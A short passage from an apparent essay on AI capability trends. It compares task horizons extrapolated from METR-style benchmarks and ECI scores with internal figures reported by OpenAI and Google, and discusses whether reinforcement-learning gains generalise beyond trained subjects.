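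A slowdown might also appear first in work that METR's automatically scored tasks leave out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for real work inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. Real work is messier and harder to score than METR's tasks, so a shorter horizon is unsurprising, and four months is too short to establish a trend. The slower growth fits Ord's view that RL's gains are largely confined to the subjects that developers train on.
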